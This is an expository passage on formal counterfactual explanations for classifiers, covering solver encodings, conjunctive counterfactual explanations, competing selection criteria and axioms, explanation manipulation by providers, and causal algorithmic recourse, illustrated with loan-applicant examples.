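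The program translates the trees into logical clauses for a MaxSAT solver. Hard clauses must hold, such as the requirement that a flower follow exactly one path through each tree. Soft clauses are weighted by the scores at the ends of the paths, and the solver maximises the total weight of those it satisfies. To test whether a petal length of 1.4 guarantees the species setosa, the program fixes that value and has the solver maximise each other species' lead over setosa. Setosa scores 0.72, while versicolor can reach at most 0.64 and virginica stays at −0.42. Neither can match setosa's score, so petal length is an AXp by itself.

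Neural networks need a different encoding. Many consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, give each unit a yes-or-no variable that records whether it is on or off. Once these variables are fixed, the network is linear, and standard optimisation software can handle problems that combine yes-or-no variables with linear constraints. A network with 24 ReLUs has almost 17 million on-off patterns, but a solver can usually exclude large groups of them without trying each one.

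Khouna and colleagues compared four kinds of solver for finding the closest counterfactual point in tree ensembles. They used ten datasets and, in the standard setting, ensembles of 100 trees, each up to five levels deep.

| Solver | How it represents the problem | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint programming | one variable per feature, ranging over intervals or categories | most settings |
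| MaxSAT | true-or-false statements with weights | forests in which each tree casts one vote |
| Mixed integer linear programming | linear inequalities, with some whole-number variables | some moderately complex models, mainly if the time for setting up the problem does not count |
| Satisfiability modulo theories | a series of yes-or-no questions about logic and arithmetic | one of 3,380 comparisons |

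MaxSAT works well when each tree casts one vote, because a majority vote is close to pure logic. When each tree contributes a numerical confidence instead, the logical encoding becomes much larger. For these forests, the median search time ranged across datasets from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds with constraint programming and from 5.8 to 62 seconds with mixed integer programming. Both methods proved their answer optimal within fifteen minutes in more than 99 per cent of cases.

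### From a point to a guarantee

The closest point is still only a point. If the bank tells Alice that it would have accepted Carol's application, Alice does not learn whether she could also move to the suburbs or change jobs. Ignatiev and colleagues, in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced conjunctive counterfactual explanations (CFXps) to supply this information. A CFXp for an instance s has three parts:

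- a set Y of changed features;
- a witness w, an instance with a different decision that agrees with s on every feature outside Y;
- a support D, a set of features outside Y that must keep their actual values.

Together they have to satisfy the following condition:

for every instance s′, if s′ agrees with w on Y and with s on D, then f(s′) ≠ f(s).

Features outside both Y and D can take any value. Y must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it could play the same role. If there are more than two possible decisions, we can replace "f(s′) ≠ f(s)" with the requirement that s′ receive a particular decision.

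The algorithm combines the two deletion procedures from earlier. It first finds a CXp for the actual instance, together with the witness the solver returns. It then finds an AXp for the witness, keeping the changed features fixed throughout. The other features that remain fixed at the end form the support.

For Alice, the first step gives the CXp {ownership}, with Carol as the witness. The second step asks what guarantees Carol's loan.

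| Feature of Carol's application | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | none, because it is the changed feature | stays fixed |
| Employment | would every owner who is not male and lives in the centre get a loan? No, not without a job. | stays fixed |
| Gender | would every employed owner in the centre get a loan? Yes. | free |
| Address | would every employed owner get a loan? Yes. | free |

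Carol's AXp is that she is employed and owns property, so the support is employment. Alice's explanation is "own property and stay employed, whatever your gender and address". If the first step had found the CXp {gender} instead, her explanation would have been "be male and stay employed, whatever your address and whether or not you own property".

The algorithm can skip the test for ownership because ownership must be necessary. If Carol's job alone guaranteed her loan, it would have guaranteed one for Alice too, since she also has a job. In general, if we could free one of the changed features without losing the guarantee, we could return it to its original value and still have a different decision. A smaller set of changes would then have been enough, which contradicts the minimality of the CXp.

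Alice's explanation is also more stable than an ordinary counterfactual. "If Alice were male, the bank would accept her" becomes false once we add "and unemployed", but the CFXp for the same change already includes the condition that she stays employed. The CFXp holds at every instance it describes, however distant, so adding a compatible condition cannot make it false.

The support can depend on the order of the tests. Suppose an unemployed man who owns property would get a loan if he had a job. Being employed and male would guarantee the loan, and so would being employed and owning property. If the algorithm tests gender first, it stops holding gender fixed, and the resulting advice is to find work and keep his property. If it tests ownership first, the advice is to find work and remain male. Both explanations are correct, but the first suggests that he shouldn't sell his property, while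 the second shows that he could sell it and still get the loan.

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the sets of changed features in CFXps are exactly the CXps, because we can always make the condition true by putting every unchanged feature into the support. In that case, the guarantee covers only the witness. A CFXp can add to a CXp only by leaving some of the remaining features free, so its value depends on how many are free.

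### How the methods compare in practice

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,755 decisions from 21 datasets, with 7 to 60 features each. For every dataset they trained a neural network with 24 ReLUs and a tree ensemble with 50 trees per class, each tree having at most four levels of questions. They used MaxSAT for the trees and mixed integer programming for the networks.

The program found a CFXp for every decision. For the tree ensembles, each search took 2.1 seconds on average, and half finished within 0.5 seconds. For the networks, the average was 0.3 seconds.

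Ignatiev and colleagues also tried to compute the full closest-world explanation for each decision of the tree ensembles, which for Alice is "male or owner". In 428 cases, or 11 per cent, the program hit the limit of 300 seconds. The average is 52 seconds even if each of these cases is counted as exactly 300 seconds. The program takes this long because it must list every closest instance with a different decision before it can finish. When it did finish, it had listed 118 such instances on average and 17,697 in the worst case. For a tree ensemble, an "instance" here means a combination of intervals. A neural network has no such intervals, so a numerical feature can give infinitely many equally close instances, and they did not attempt the task for neural networks.

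The next comparison was with programs that return a single point. The table gives the average number of features changed and the average time per decision.

| Method | Trees: features changed | Trees: seconds | Networks: features changed | Networks: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFXp | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| DiCE | 2.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Growing Spheres | 3.5 | 5.5 | 9.8 | 27.6 |
| Wachter | 20.6 | 41.1 | 20.1 | 4.2 |

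In all but one case, DiCE found a point that actually changed the decision. Growing Spheres failed in 63 cases, all of them for networks. The Wachter method failed in 8 per cent of cases for trees and 11 per cent for networks.

The Wachter method looks worst in the table, but it minimises the scaled size of the changes, while the table counts a feature as changed even if it moves by a tiny amount. The version in the experiment also aimed for a probability of 1, the kind of target that Mothilal and colleagues had criticised for encouraging large changes. Ignatiev and colleagues also departed from the original form of DiCE by using a mode that tries random changes instead of following gradients. They asked for only one point, so its diversity measure had no effect.

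CFXps changed no more features than DiCE in 87 per cent of cases for trees and 80 per cent for networks. In the network for the promoters dataset, however, this was true in only 19 per cent of cases, and CFXps changed about six features on average while DiCE changed four. The deletion method does not always find the shortest CXp.

### How much does the guarantee cover?

In the tree ensembles, 58 per cent of features were free on average, and almost every CFXp covered more than its witness. Some of these features were trivially free because the ensemble never used them. For example, the ensemble for promoters used only one of 58 features, so the other 57 were bound to be free. Among the features the ensembles did use, 49 per cent were free.

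The guarantees for neural networks were much narrower. In their explanations, 17 per cent of features were free. The 22 per cent of CFXps that covered only the witness guaranteed no more than an ordinary counterfactual point.

One cause was that about a third of the witnesses lay almost exactly on the boundary between two decisions, where a small change to another feature can reverse the outcome. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore added an optional step that moves the witness as far past the boundary as possible without changing any further features. The step took about four milliseconds per decision, raised the share of free features to 22 per cent and lowered the share of single-point explanations to 12 per cent.

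The wider guarantee may require a larger change. In the earlier lending example, an income of £45,000 brings the applicant to exactly 0.5, so she must also keep her two years in the job. At £50,000 she would reach 0.5 with no time in the job, so that feature can take any value. Some applicants would prefer the lower target, and others the freedom to change jobs. The definition fixes a changed feature at the witness's value, so the CFXp for £45,000 does not formally cover an income of £46,000, although this lender would accept it.

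One could also compute an AXp for a point that another program has found. With DiCE's points, this gave guarantees about as wide as those of CFXps. But in 23 per cent of cases for trees, the AXp left out at least one feature that DiCE had changed. With the Wachter method, this happened in 99 per cent of cases. Ignatiev and colleagues regard this as a drawback, because the guarantee no longer matches the recommended changes. It can also be useful, since any changed feature that the AXp leaves out can return to its original value without affecting the decision. If a program's recommended changes for Alice were to become a man and buy property, the AXp "employed and an owner" would show that she could skip the first change. The shortened list might still not be minimal, whereas a CFXp's list always is.

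It is unclear how far exact methods will scale. Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, report that methods based on SAT and MaxSAT often fail as trees get deeper and more numerous, and propose using sets of rules instead. For neural networks larger than the tiny ones in the 2026 experiment, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a line of work that limits the guarantee to inputs near the actual one and checks it with software built to verify neural networks. Alice could use a CFXp restricted in this way to learn which small changes to her other features were safe, but it would not cover large changes.

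## How should one choose among competing explanations?

Alice would have got the loan if she had been an owner or if she had been a man. Either change alone would have been enough, so both explanations are correct. A program that reports only one needs a rule for choosing. Researchers usually ask for the "smallest" or the "closest" change, but several rules fit those words and can select different explanations.

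### Three rules, three answers

Another applicant, Dan, earns £30,000 a year, has spent two years in his job and owes £8,000. His lender approves anyone who meets at least one of these conditions:

- an income of £45,000 or more;
- three years or more in the job, and debts of £6,000 or less;
- an income of £33,000 or more, and three years or more in the job.

Dan meets none of them. He could qualify by earning £15,000 more ("income only"), by staying another year and paying off £2,000 ("job and debt"), or by staying another year and earning £3,000 more ("income and job").

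If we want to change the fewest features, we choose the explanation that changes only income. CXps use minimality by inclusion instead, which rejects a set of features only when changing just some of them would have been enough. Under this rule {income} passes, and so does {job, debt}, because neither change would be enough without the other. {Income, job} fails, because a change of income could have been enough by itself.

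Choosing by distance gives a third answer. Suppose we divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is £10,000 for income, three years for time in the job and £4,000 for debt. The scaled changes add up to 1.5 for income only, 0.83 for job and debt, and 0.63 for income and job. Income and job is therefore the closest explanation, although it was ruled out under inclusion. Inclusion depends only on which features change, so a raise of £3,000 counts the same as a raise of £15,000.

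The distances also depend on how much other people's incomes vary. In the table, only the MAD of income differs between the rows.

| MAD of income | Income only | Job and debt | Income and job | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 3.00 | 0.83 | 0.93 | job and debt |
| £10,000 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.63 | income and job |
| £40,000 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.41 | income only |

Three lenders with identical rules would therefore give Dan different advice if their customers' incomes varied by different amounts. Counting the changed features avoids this, but it ignores the size of each change, and the count depends on how the form divides up the facts.

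### The usual criteria

Most programs and benchmarks use several criteria at once. In the formulas below, x is the actual instance, x′ is the altered one, and M is the number of features.

Sparsity concerns how many features change. Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2025), in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, measure it as

(number of features on which x′ differs from x) / M

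which is one third for income only and two thirds for Dan's other options. Low values are better on this definition. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, instead gives the share of features that stay the same, so high values are better. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which version they are reading.

Proximity is how far the counterfactual x′ is from the original instance x, and the MAD-scaled distance is a common measure of it. Bobek and colleagues use one minus the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the vectors x and x′. If someone's income and savings are 0.2 and 0.4 on scales from 0 to 1, doubling both leaves the angle unchanged, so the measure gives the same perfect score as changing nothing.

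Plausibility is how well x′ resembles inputs that occur in reality. One measure, which Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) use in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, is an outlier score:

d(x′, a) / d(a, b)

Here a is the closest person to x′ in the data who deserved the favourable decision and got it, and b is the closest such person to a. If x′ is 0.6 away from a, and a is 0.2 away from b, the score is 3. Scores above 1 mark x′ as an outlier. Bobek and colleagues instead check whether the values in x′ fit the relationships between features, which they learn from data or take from experts. The two measures can disagree, because an unusually high income and large mortgage may fit together even if hardly anyone in the data has either.

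Diversity is a property of a set of explanations. DiCE measures it with a determinant, and *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) adds the average and the minimum distance between pairs. Suppose a program returns two identical explanations and a third at distance 6 from both. The average distance is 4, which suggests a diverse set, but the minimum and the determinant are both 0 because of the duplicate. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) instead uses "diversity" to mean how independent the changed features within a single explanation are of one another.

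A counterfactual is actionable if the person could make the change it describes. Methods normally treat actionability as a constraint rather than a score. The program by Bobek and colleagues, for example, accepts limits on each feature and a list of features that must not change. No general formula is possible because, as *DCFO* (2025) points out, constraints and preferences differ between users.

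Robustness means that an explanation survives small disturbances. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, found four kinds that researchers study separately, and *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) defines each of them:

- Model changes: if retraining turns the model f into a slightly different model f′, then f′(x′) = f(x′).
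- Model multiplicity: a person does not lose out because an organisation happened to choose one of several equally accurate models.
- Noisy execution: the new decision still holds if the person ends up near x′ rather than exactly at it.
- Input changes: similar people who receive the same decision also receive similar explanations.

If Dan raises his income to the £45,000 his explanation specified, but the lender has since raised its threshold to £46,000, the explanation was not robust to changes in the lender's decision rule. If he reaches only £44,800, it was not robust to small shortfalls in carrying out the change.

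### Which criteria conflict?

Choosing a counterfactual for its proximity often means giving up some plausibility and robustness. The closest instance with a different decision usually lies just past the boundary, where a small shift can reverse the outcome, while typical members of the other class tend to lie further from the boundary. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) describes the same conflict between proximity and "discriminative power", which favours dense regions where the other class dominates. However, plausible counterfactuals are often also robust. *Generating robust counterfactual explanations* (2023) cites experiments in which counterfactuals in dense areas of the data were more robust.

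Diversity among explanations trades off against their proximity to the actual instance. If two explanations are at distance D from each other, one or both must be D/2 or more from the instance. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports this trade-off in experiments with an exact solver.

Diversity can also reduce plausibility, because strong relationships between features leave few realistic ways to vary them. Bobek and colleagues compared eight methods on 140 datasets, using each to generate three counterfactuals per instance. Wachter and colleagues' method ranked high for diversity but low for plausibility. It has no diversity term, so the variety came mostly from randomness between runs. Bobek and colleagues' own method ranked first for plausibility and behind three others for diversity. Its plausibility ranking is partly due to the benchmark using the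 same measure that the method optimises.

Sparsity and proximity conflict for Dan, because the explanation that changes only one feature also makes the largest total change. This is not typical, since methods in the same benchmark that changed fewer features also tended to stay closer to the original input. But *DiCoFlex* (2025) describes a method that did well on diversity, plausibility and proximity in exchange for slightly worse sparsity, and concludes that no existing method does best on every measure.

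Actionability can leave nothing to choose from. If Alice could change only her address, she would have no actionable explanation at all.

Researchers usually settle these conflicts by adding up the penalties. Bobek and colleagues scale their penalties for diversity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility from roughly 0 to 1 and weight them equally, which they call a neutral default. With equal weights, they don't have to tune weights for 140 datasets, but they still have to assume, for example, that the worst possible sparsity is as bad as the worst possible plausibility. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) notes that researchers rarely justify how they combine criteria.

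*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a method that postpones the choice of weights. The method collects explanations from several programs and discards an explanation if another is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the rest. The remaining explanations form the Pareto front. With a MAD of £10,000, Dan's option of changing his job and debt is discarded, because changing his income and job involves as many features and a shorter distance. Changing only his income stays on the front because it involves one feature, and changing his income and job stays because it is the closest option.

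If too many explanations remain, the method picks the one nearest to an "ideal point", an imaginary explanation with the best value found on each criterion. Dan's ideal point would have one changed feature and a distance of 0.63. If we scale both criteria so that the better of his two remaining explanations scores 0 and the worse scores 1, the two tie, because each is best on one criterion and worst on the other. Stefanowski counts it as an advantage that users don't have to state their preferences, but only Dan's preferences could sensibly break this tie.

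### Nine axioms

One can ask what any explanation method ought to do and prove which requirements are compatible, instead of scoring individual explanations. Amgoud and Cooper take this approach in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*. They define an explainer as a function that takes a classifier and an instance and returns a set of explanations, each a set of feature values. They then state nine axioms for explainers.

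| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every instance gets at least one explanation. |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty. |
| Equivalence | Instances with the same decision get the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that the instance has. |
| Coreness | An explanation contains only values that every instance with the same decision has. |
| Sceptical Validity | Replacing exactly the values in the explanation changes the decision, whatever the new values are. |
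| Novelty | An explanation contains only values that the instance lacks. |
| Strong Validity | Every instance that has the values in the explanation gets a different decision from the actual one. |
| Weak Validity | Putting the values in the explanation into the actual instance changes its decision. |

The axioms reflect two ways of reading an explanation E. Feasibility, Coreness and Sceptical Validity suit "if it were not the case that E, the decision would have been different", where E is part of the actual instance. The last three suit "if it were the case that E, the decision would have been different", where E describes an alternative. "Feasibility" here does not refer to whether a person could make a change.

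Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations of axioms are impossible, so no explainer can satisfy any of these combinations for every classifier and instance. The example of Alice's bank proves this for the combination of Success, Novelty and Strong Validity. By Success, the explainer must give Alice some explanation. By Novelty, this can contain only values that she lacks, which are "unemployed", "male", "owner" and "outside the centre". An unemployed man who owns property outside the centre has all four, so he has every value in any such explanation. The bank rejects him, as it rejected Alice, so the explanation violates Strong Validity.

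The proof also shows why Alice's CFXps need a support, namely her job.

Success, Feasibility and Weak Validity are incompatible. By Success, there is an explanation, and by Feasibility, it contains only values the instance already has. Putting those values into the instance leaves it unchanged, so the decision cannot change, but Weak Validity requires it to change.

Some axioms also imply others. For example, Strong Validity implies Weak Validity because the altered instance is one of the instances that have the explanation's values. Any combination of axioms is possible unless these implications or the seven impossibility results exclude it.

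### Five types of counterfactual

Amgoud and Cooper's main example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and her favourite activity.

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

They prove that certain sets of axioms correspond exactly to five types of explanation. For example, an explainer satisfies Novelty and Strong Validity if and only if everything it returns is a "sceptical sufficient reason". The next table gives the axioms for each type and, for three of the instances, all the explanations that consist of a single value.

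| Type | Axioms | Hot, climbing (beach) | Mild, climbing (mountain) | Freezing, reading (cinema) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Coreness, Non-Triviality | hot | none | none |
| Sceptical necessary reason | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | hot | mild; climbing | none |
| Global sufficient reason | Strong Validity | mild; freezing | hot; reading | hot |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | Novelty, Strong Validity | mild; freezing | hot; reading | hot |
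| Credulous sufficient reason | Novelty, Weak Validity | mild; freezing | hot; freezing; reading; skiing | hot; skiing |

A global necessary reason is a value shared by every instance that receives a given decision. All beach trips happen on hot days, so "hot" is a global necessary reason for them. Mountain trips have no shared value, because some happen on mild days with a climber and others on freezing days with a skier.

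Sceptical necessary reasons concern one instance. When a climber goes to the mountain on a mild day, changing the temperature alone or the activity alone would always rule out the mountain. But "mild and climbing" together is not a sceptical necessary reason, because changing both could give a skier on a freezing day, who also goes to the mountain. When a reader goes to the cinema on a freezing day, there is no sceptical necessary reason, because a reader on a mild day, a climber on a freezing day and a skier on a mild day would all go there too.

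Global sufficient reasons are values that rule out a decision wherever they occur. "Hot" rules out the mountain, and so does the combination "freezing and climbing". When the day is mild and the friend prefers climbing, that combination is not a sceptical sufficient reason, because such reasons may contain only new values and "climbing" is not new. The two types therefore differ only in longer explanations, which the table omits.

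A credulous sufficient reason only has to work in the instance at hand. If the friend who likes reading preferred skiing instead, she would go to the mountain on a freezing day, so "skiing" qualifies. Preferring skiing does not always rule out the cinema, since a skier goes there on a mild day.

Amgoud and Cooper think that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people best because they are short and cover every possible change at once. They base this on general research showing that people like concise explanations, not on a test of the five types. Being concise also means leaving out detail. For example, the climber learns that any other temperature would change the plan, but not that heat leads to the beach and frost to the cinema.

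### Two traps in the terminology

Sceptical Validity is a real guarantee only for explanations that consist of actual values. The axiom concerns instances that differ from the actual one by losing exactly the values in the explanation. An instance cannot lose values it never had, so every non-empty explanation made only of new values satisfies the axiom trivially. For the freezing day with a reader, "mild" satisfies it, although she would still go to the cinema if the day were mild. Credulous sufficient reasons also always satisfy it, but only because there are no such instances to check.

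The term "sufficient reason" is also ambiguous. Ignatiev and colleagues note that some researchers use it for an AXp, which guarantees the actual decision, while Amgoud and Cooper use it for a reason that leads to a different decision. Alice's AXp is "not male and not an owner", whereas "employed and an owner" is a global sufficient reason against her rejection. This global reason contains exactly the values that one of her CFXps specifies, including the CFXp's support.

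The term "necessary reason" is similarly confusing, because some authors use it for a CXp. A CXp requires only that some change to its features alters the decision, while a sceptical necessary reason requires that every way of changing all its features at once alters it. On the form with three kinds of housing, housing is a CXp for Alice but not a sceptical necessary reason, because a mortgage would not get her the loan.

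### Every choice is a ranking

Amgoud and Cooper also describe exactly which explainers satisfy Success, Novelty and Weak Validity. They are the ones that use a "faithful" ranking of all sets of values and return whatever comes top. A faithful ranking places every set of new values that changes the decision above all other sets.

The proof is short. Every classifier in their framework uses at least two classes, so some set of new values always changes the decision. The top of a faithful ranking therefore consists of such sets, and all three axioms hold. Conversely, given an explainer that satisfies the axioms, we can build a faithful ranking by putting its explanations first, then all other sets of new values that change the decision, then everything else.

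According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing methods return credulous sufficient reasons, including those that minimise the number of changed features, the set of changed features or any measure of distance. Each method uses a different ranking, so Dan's three answers come from three rankings of the same candidates.

The theorem shows that these methods share a common form, but it doesn't establish which one is best. A program that always recommended the largest possible change would also satisfy the three axioms. The axioms determine what kind of claim an explanation makes, but ranking requires a separate criterion.

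### Who chooses?

The organisation that makes the decision usually also ranks the explanations. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that this involves value judgements that a formula tends to hide. One lender's data might imply that a year in the job is worth $5,000 of income, while a competitor's data imply $10,000. Suppose an applicant could qualify either by earning $7,500 more or by staying in the job another year. The first lender would recommend staying and the second would recommend earning more, but neither would know which is easier for the applicant.

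Barocas and colleagues suggest measuring distance by how much money, effort or time a change would require of the person. But the burden of a change differs between people and depends on goals unrelated to the loan. Someone who is about to change jobs for better health insurance will not stay in their current job to lengthen their employment record. To account for this, a lender would have to collect information about applicants' health, families and plans, which would invade their privacy.

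The right ranking also depends on what the explanation is for. If Alice wants a loan next year, "own property" is more useful than "be male". But if she wants to know whether to challenge the decision, a program that reports only features she can change leaves out the fact she most needs, that she would have got the loan if she were male. Barocas and colleagues warn that such explanations could conceal the role of characteristics such as race and make people believe that the outcome depended on things they could control.

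US credit law has long required lenders to give "principal reasons" for a refusal, in practice no more than four. Official guidance suggests finding them by comparing an applicant's score on each factor with the average among all applicants, or among those who only just passed. This method identifies the applicant's greatest weaknesses, which may be the hardest to change.

A provider can also choose an explanation in its own interest. An explanation of how to get a loan has to assume an interest rate, and a lender could pick the rate that earns it the most. It could also choose among explanation programs. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows that ten counterfactual algorithms gave widely varying explanations. This variety does little harm when the provider and the recipient want the same thing, but otherwise the provider has a reason to pick the explanation that suits it best.

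### Models built to mislead

Slack and colleagues showed that a model can be trained to make its counterfactual explanations misleading. Auditors sometimes compare how much men's and women's inputs would have to change to get a favourable decision, and treat similar averages as a sign of fairness. Slack and colleagues trained neural networks on credit and crime data to pass this kind of test. But when the inputs of a favoured group were altered slightly, the search for counterfactuals recommended much smaller changes. On the crime data, where the groups consisted of communities rather than individuals, the average recommended change shrank by a factor of 2 to 20, depending on the explanation method. On the credit data it roughly halved. The networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones in most cases, and an outlier score did not reveal the manipulation.

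The deception works because the searches used by DiCE and by Wachter and colleagues can end at different instances when they start from different points. Slack and colleagues found that adding random noise at the start of the search, using fewer features and using smaller models all made manipulation harder, but the noise and the smaller models also reduced the classifier's accuracy.

They also called for explanations with optimality guarantees, which exact solvers provide. If a solver has found the closest instance with a different decision, changing the starting point cannot lead to a closer one. An exact solver therefore protects an audit against this deception, but not against a provider choosing a distance measure to suit itself.

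### Letting the user choose

The obvious reply to these worries is to let the affected person choose. DiCE, by Mothilal and colleagues, lets users state which features they can change and within what limits. If Dan knows he cannot get a raise, he can exclude income, which leaves job and debt as the features that can change.

One can also offer several explanations instead of choosing one. Wachter and colleagues thought that a diverse set would often be more informative than the single closest counterfactual under a preferred metric. The provider then doesn't need to know which change is easiest for the recipient, as long as one of the explanations suits them. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) recommends sets because a search may return very different single explanations for nearly identical people, and giving each person several diverse explanations makes them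 more robust.

Both replies have limits. People may not be able to state all their constraints in advance, and someone has to decide which explanations go into the set. If Dan received all three of his explanations, he would also know his lender's entire rule. Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist disclosing this much, since they want to protect their models and stop applicants from gaming them. Some companies nevertheless offer simulators that let people try out changes to their credit record.

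Barocas and colleagues propose considering a legal duty for providers to explain decisions in the recipient's best interests, like the duty lawyers owe their clients. At a minimum, they demand that providers disclose how they generate explanations. Dan could then see that "closest" meant closest on a scale based on other people's incomes, though he still would not learn the lender's rule.

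## What can be held equal when features depend on each other?

The advice that Dan should earn £15,000 more assumes that every other entry on his form would stay the same. But people with higher incomes often save or spend more, and if Dan changed employers to get the raise, his years in the job would go back to zero.

A sentence such as "if your income were higher, the bank would accept you" combines two questions. The *ceteris paribus* question, about the model, is what the classifier would output if we raised the income on this application and left the other entries alone. The *mutatis mutandis* question, about the world, is what the bank would decide if this person really earned more and applied again. Only the second requires knowing how a raise would change the rest of the application.

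### One raise, two answers

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show how much the answers can differ. In their example, a lender accepts an applicant if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. One applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, so her total is only $200,000. People in the example save 30 per cent of any increase in salary.

| | Salary | Savings | Salary + 5 × savings |
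|---|---|---|---|
| Actual application | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Higher salary, same savings | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| Higher savings, same salary | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Higher salary, savings follow | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

In the last row, each extra dollar of salary counts once directly and another 1.5 times through savings (0.3 × 5), so a $10,000 raise closes the $25,000 gap.

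Both salary figures are correct. The rule requires a salary of $100,000 on an application that lists $25,000 in savings, but this applicant only has to earn $85,000. If she aimed for the higher figure, she would seek a raise two and a half times as large as she needs. To match the application in the second row, she would also have to spend the $7,500 she would normally save from that raise.

All-else-equal advice can also understate the change a person needs to make. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that requires income to exceed spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so she needs 0.5 more income if her spending stays fixed. But if she spends a share α of every raise, she needs 0.5/(1 − α) more. That comes to 1 unit if she spends half of each raise, and no raise is enough if she spends all of it.

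Sometimes the recommended change achieves nothing. In another example from Karimi and colleagues, a model predicts a better rice harvest at a higher altitude. But moving the paddy 100 metres uphill also lowers the temperature by about 1°C, so the predicted harvest may not improve.

Some features change just because time passes. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old who learns that she needs $14,000 in her account rather than $4,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year and save it, so she will reapply at 34 with the right balance but a different age and income. Whether the bank accepts her depends on how its model treats age and income, which the explanation did not mention.

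### Modelling the consequences

To work out such consequences, researchers use structural causal models, which Judea Pearl developed. A structural causal model has an equation for each feature, which computes it from its direct causes and from background conditions that the model leaves unexplained. The loan example needs two equations:

salary = U₁

savings = 0.3 × salary + U₂

U₁ and U₂ are the background conditions. The causal graph shows which features directly affect which others, and here it has a single arrow from salary to savings.

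An intervention replaces one feature's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations in place. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) compares it to an idealised experiment in which only one factor changes and the change then spreads along the causal paths. Predicting the effect on one person takes three steps:

1. Infer the background conditions from the actual instance. The applicant has $2,500 more than 30 per cent of her salary, so U₂ is $2,500.
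2. Replace the equation for salary with "salary = $85,000".
3. Recompute everything else. Her savings become 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500, which is $28,000.

If she borrowed $5,000 from her family instead, she would be intervening on her savings, and her salary would not change. Karimi and colleagues also allow interventions that add to an equation rather than replace it. A borrower who keeps saving adds the family's money to what she would have saved anyway. A rice grower who builds a climate-controlled greenhouse, by contrast, overrides the effect of altitude on temperature.

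Recourse means actions by which a person could obtain a different decision. Karimi and colleagues propose searching for the intervention that achieves this with the least effort, instead of the closest instance that the classifier accepts. The search can then treat a credit score, for example, as something that responds to other changes but that nobody can alter directly. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) explains that the effort an action takes depends on changes to the causes and not to their effects, so the applicant's extra $3,000 in savings adds nothing to the effort of getting her raise. The same work compares a counterfactual explanation to heading straight for the nearest mountain refuge, and causal recourse to choosing a route with a topographic map, which may lead to a different refuge.

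Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the recommended features generally leads to the predicted instance only if those features don't affect others. The decision may still change if the person ends up elsewhere. For example, a salary of $100,000 would take the applicant to $262,500, well past the threshold.

Karimi and colleagues also compared the two kinds of advice on German credit data, for 50 people whom a model had classed as risky. Following all-else-equal advice took on average 39 per cent more effort than the easiest intervention for one type of model and 65 per cent more for another. For one 32-year-old man, the all-else-equal advice was to wait six years, whereas the easiest intervention was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period. These comparisons assume that the causal equations, which were estimated by linear regression,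 are correct.

### What does causal recourse require one to know?

The method needs the causal graph and the equations, and it assumes that no hidden factor influences several features at once. Karimi and colleagues call this dependence on the true causal model the method's main limitation. They add that all-else-equal advice also depends on a causal assumption, either that the features do not affect one another or that people can hold them fixed without effort.

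Even unlimited data may not determine which equations are correct. Plečko and colleagues show this with two small models, which we can read as describing a course and a test. People score 0 on average without the course and 1 with it, and the pass mark is 1. One person scored 0.5 without the course. In one model, she would also be half a point above average with the course, scoring 1.5 and passing. In the other, the course reverses people's positions around the average, so she would score 0.5 and fail. Scores are spread symmetrically around the average, so both models predict the same results for any group of people with or without the course. No survey or experiment can distinguish them, because nobody can take the same test both with and without the course under identical conditions.

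Background conditions can also change between attempts. In another example from Plečko and colleagues, a student fails an exam with a score of 0, the pass mark is 1, and attending office hours adds exactly 1. If everything else stayed the same, attending would guarantee that she passed the second time. But if only her ability stays the same, while her stress and sleep vary between exams, her chance of passing is one half with the numbers they chose. They therefore develop ways of learning from records of the same people before and after those people acted on advice.

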